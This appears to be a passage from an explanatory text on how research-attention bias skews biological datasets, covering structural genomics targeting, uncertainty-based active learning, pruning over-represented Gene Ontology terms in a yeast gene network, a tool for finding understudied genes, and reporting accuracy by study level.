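The method works because related proteins usually have similar structures. Once researchers have solved the structure of one member of a family, they can often build approximate computer models of the others. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2009), in *Structural genomics is the largest contributor of novel structural leverage*, describe how the centres grouped proteins into families and chose targets from the largest families with little or no coverage, so one experiment could cover thousands of sequences.

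*The Impact of Structural Genomics* (Chandonia and Brenner, 2006) compared the first years of the programme with conventional laboratories. In the table, a fold is the overall arrangement of a protein's parts, and a superfamily is a group of distantly related families.

| | PSI centres | Conventional laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures that were the first in their family | 20.4% | 5% |
| Domains with a new fold or superfamily | 16.0% | 4.0% |
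| Cost per structure | $211,000 | $250,000–300,000 |
| Cost per first structure in a family | $1.0 million | $1.5–5.5 million |
| Cost per new fold or superfamily | $2.2 million | $2.0–7.3 million |

The PSI centres were cheaper per structure, but most of their advantage came from choosing different proteins. The cost estimates are rough, partly because the figure for conventional laboratories had no published method and the PSI structures tended to be smaller. Chandonia and Brenner also worked at one of the centres.

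In 2000, Brenner co-wrote a forecast that careful targeting might raise the share of new folds and superfamilies to about 40%, but the programme reached only 16%. About 8% of the PSI's structures were nearly identical in sequence to earlier ones. *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty* raises the possibility that the sampling frame was partly responsible for the shortage of new folds, because researchers took most targets from genome sequences that represent the tree of life unevenly.

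Later figures confirm that the targeting broadened coverage. *Trends in structural coverage of the protein universe* (2014) estimates that structural genomics programmes, including the PSI and similar efforts abroad, produced about 10% of new structures but about half of the new coverage. Over ten years, the share of protein sequence that researchers could model from a known structure rose from 30% to 40%. These figures don't measure how much the additional structures improved predictions for the remaining proteins.

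The wider field did not change its habits. Mistry and colleagues found that the number of newly covered families per 100 released structures fell from about 20 to about five over the 20 years to 2012. In the earlier comparison, papers from conventional laboratories received significantly more citations than those from the structural genomics centres, so individual scientists had little reason to switch.

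Part of the decline has a more benign explanation, because the families that remained were small and harder to study experimentally. By 2012, 56% of the families that Mistry and colleagues examined had no known structure, but these families contained only 17% of the classified protein regions. They also had more segments that cross cell membranes or lack a stable shape. Most of the population was therefore still uncovered when counted by family, but not when counted by protein region.

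Computation later filled some of the gaps. *Protein structure determination using metagenome sequence data* (2017) presents models for 614 protein families without a known structure, including 206 families of membrane proteins. The method finds pairs of positions that tend to change together during evolution, which suggests they touch in the folded protein. It could use DNA collected in bulk from the environment, so nobody had to study each protein individually. AI-Bind also uses unlabelled data when it pre-trains on molecules. Such data can improve a model, but testing the model still requires measured structures.

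### Letting the model choose what to label

In active learning, a model helps choose which cases an expert should label next. A common rule picks the cases on which the model is most uncertain, such as those with a predicted probability near 50%. This rule will select neglected cases if they are in the candidate pool and the model is more uncertain on unfamiliar cases.

It fails if the model is confidently wrong about them. In the invented set of 1,000 genes used earlier to explain missing labels, a model trained to treat unrecorded genes as negative would learn probabilities of about 0.36 for famous genes and 0.02 for obscure ones. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

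*H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*),

which is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* = 0.5. It is 0.94 bits for the famous genes and 0.14 for the obscure ones. If the model gave the same probability to every gene within each group, the expert would test all 64 unrecorded famous genes before reaching a single obscure one. If the model had learned the obscure genes' true rate of 20%, their entropy would be 0.72 bits, and small differences between genes could bring many of them to the top of the list.

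Uncertainty can also reflect noise that more labels won't remove. If experiments on a famous gene keep giving contradictory results, a rule that selects uncertain cases may keep choosing similar ones and leave thousands of genes untested.

One alternative is to train several models and pick the cases on which they disagree. This may not help if they all learned the same shortcut, just as Feng and colleagues' five guard models tended to make the same mistakes. Another is to pick cases far from the training data, although this can waste tests on faulty or irrelevant records. A simple safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of the tests, say a fifth, for cases drawn at random from the least-studied groups, so that the expert sees some neglected cases whatever the model predicts.

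A developer should hold back some of those random cases for testing instead of training on all of them. The cases the model picked are unusually hard by design, so accuracy on them doesn't estimate accuracy in the population.

### Removing over-represented cases

A builder can also prune some of the well-studied cases from the dataset. To match a population that is 10% famous, the 1,000-gene benchmark would keep all 200 obscure genes and only 22 of the 800 famous ones. The remaining 222 genes give slightly less precision than weighting, which has an effective sample size of 246. Pruning makes more sense if a single topic dominates the training data so much that the model would learn little else.

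Lee, Li and Marcotte (2007) faced this problem in *An Improved, Bias-Reduced Probabilistic Functional Gene Network of Baker's Yeast, Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, when they built a network linking genes with related functions. They used known pairs to decide how much to trust each kind of evidence. Two genes counted as a known pair if they shared a Gene Ontology term for a biological process.

This way of making pairs amplifies any imbalance. A term with *n* genes produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a term with 200 genes produces 19,900 pairs and one with 20 produces 190. In the yeast data, the term "protein biosynthesis" supplied over 27% of all pairs, while the next most common term supplied less than 5%.

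Lee and colleagues measured the effect on one kind of evidence, whether two genes change their activity together when yeast cells are heated. Among the 1,000 pairs that did so most strongly, the odds of a shared function appeared to be about 30 times those expected by chance. After the researchers removed the "protein biosynthesis" pairs, the figure fell to about 6. The evidence was strong mainly for that topic, so a network built with the original figure would have given it too much weight everywhere else.

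They therefore left the term out when they trained the new version of the network, and compared the 34,000 most confident links of the old and new versions on separate reference sets. In one set, protein synthesis supplied about 17% of the pairs, and the old network appeared more precise. When they removed those pairs, the old network's precision dropped below the new network's, which barely changed.

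The new network's results can't be attributed to pruning alone, because Lee and colleagues also changed the source of the known pairs, added data and improved the scoring. The heat experiment is cleaner evidence, since only the reference pairs differed.

They note that protein synthesis, their example, has many annotations partly because scientists find it interesting and easy to study, but also because the cell's protein-making machinery contains many genes. Deleting the whole term therefore discards real information. Capping the number of pairs per term is gentler, since it limits the dominance of large topics without removing them. Neither option adds information about genes that nobody has studied.

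### Helping researchers choose neglected genes

Researchers leave out many neglected genes when they decide which experimental results to pursue. Richardson and colleagues built a free program, Find My Understudied Genes, to influence that decision. A user enters a list of genes from an experiment and filters it by properties that affect which genes a laboratory can study. The program shows how many articles exist about the genes in the original list and about those that pass the filters. A user can also search for genes that are well known in general but have not been studied in a particular disease.

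The filters are based on an analysis of 45 factors that might influence which genes researchers highlight. Of these, 33 were significantly associated with that choice in at least one type of experiment. Among the yes-or-no factors, the most informative was whether a large public catalogue offered a plasmid, a ready-made piece of DNA for working with the gene. Richardson and colleagues suspect that laboratories produce such materials for genes they already study.

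There is still little evidence that the program helps. The team used an early version to pick out Sfpq, a gene that nobody had investigated in ageing. This led them to hypothesize that long genes become less active as animals age, which they then supported with data from several species. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months, which makes the result more credible but leaves open whether the program was needed to find it. A better test would be to give the program to randomly chosen laboratories and count how many neglected genes they went on to study.

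Fear that their work will be ignored may be a poor reason for researchers to avoid less-studied genes. Richardson and colleagues report that since 2001, articles on less-studied human genes have typically received more citations than articles on popular ones. They found no significant difference in citations for the large-scale experiments that produce most of the long gene lists. Any benefit to datasets would still take years because researchers would have to do the experiments first.

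### What to report

Most datasets will remain biased after any of these remedies, so users need to know which cases a score covers. Fahsbender and colleagues recommend breaking results down across different parts of the data, such as laboratories or time periods. The same can be done for research attention. A report on the invented benchmark might include this table:

| Linked papers | Genes in population | Genes in benchmark | Accuracy | 95% margin |
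|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 | 2,000 | 800 | 95% | ±1.5 points |
| 1–100 | 14,000 | 200 | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| None | 4,000 | 0 | Not measured | – |

The plain average is still 90%. Accuracy is about 73% when the first two groups are weighted by their number of genes, but these groups cover only 80% of the population. Overall accuracy would be 58.5% if the model got every gene without papers wrong and 78.5% if it got them all right. Reporting this range is better than assuming that the unmeasured genes resemble the others.

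The text around the table should define the target population, name the sampling frame, and give the number of cases lost at each filter. It should also state how attention was measured and when the counts were taken. If the builder used weights, readers need the effective sample size as well as the number of examples. Counting untested cases separately from those with a negative result would let others judge the labels.

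A report should describe the cases not covered as well as count them. A count of 4,000 genes without linked papers is more useful if the report adds that many of them encode membrane proteins or have no suitable laboratory test. A developer can also build the table into the software, so that it shows the 70% accuracy for the group next to a prediction for a gene with three papers, and warns users that nobody has measured the model's accuracy on genes with none.
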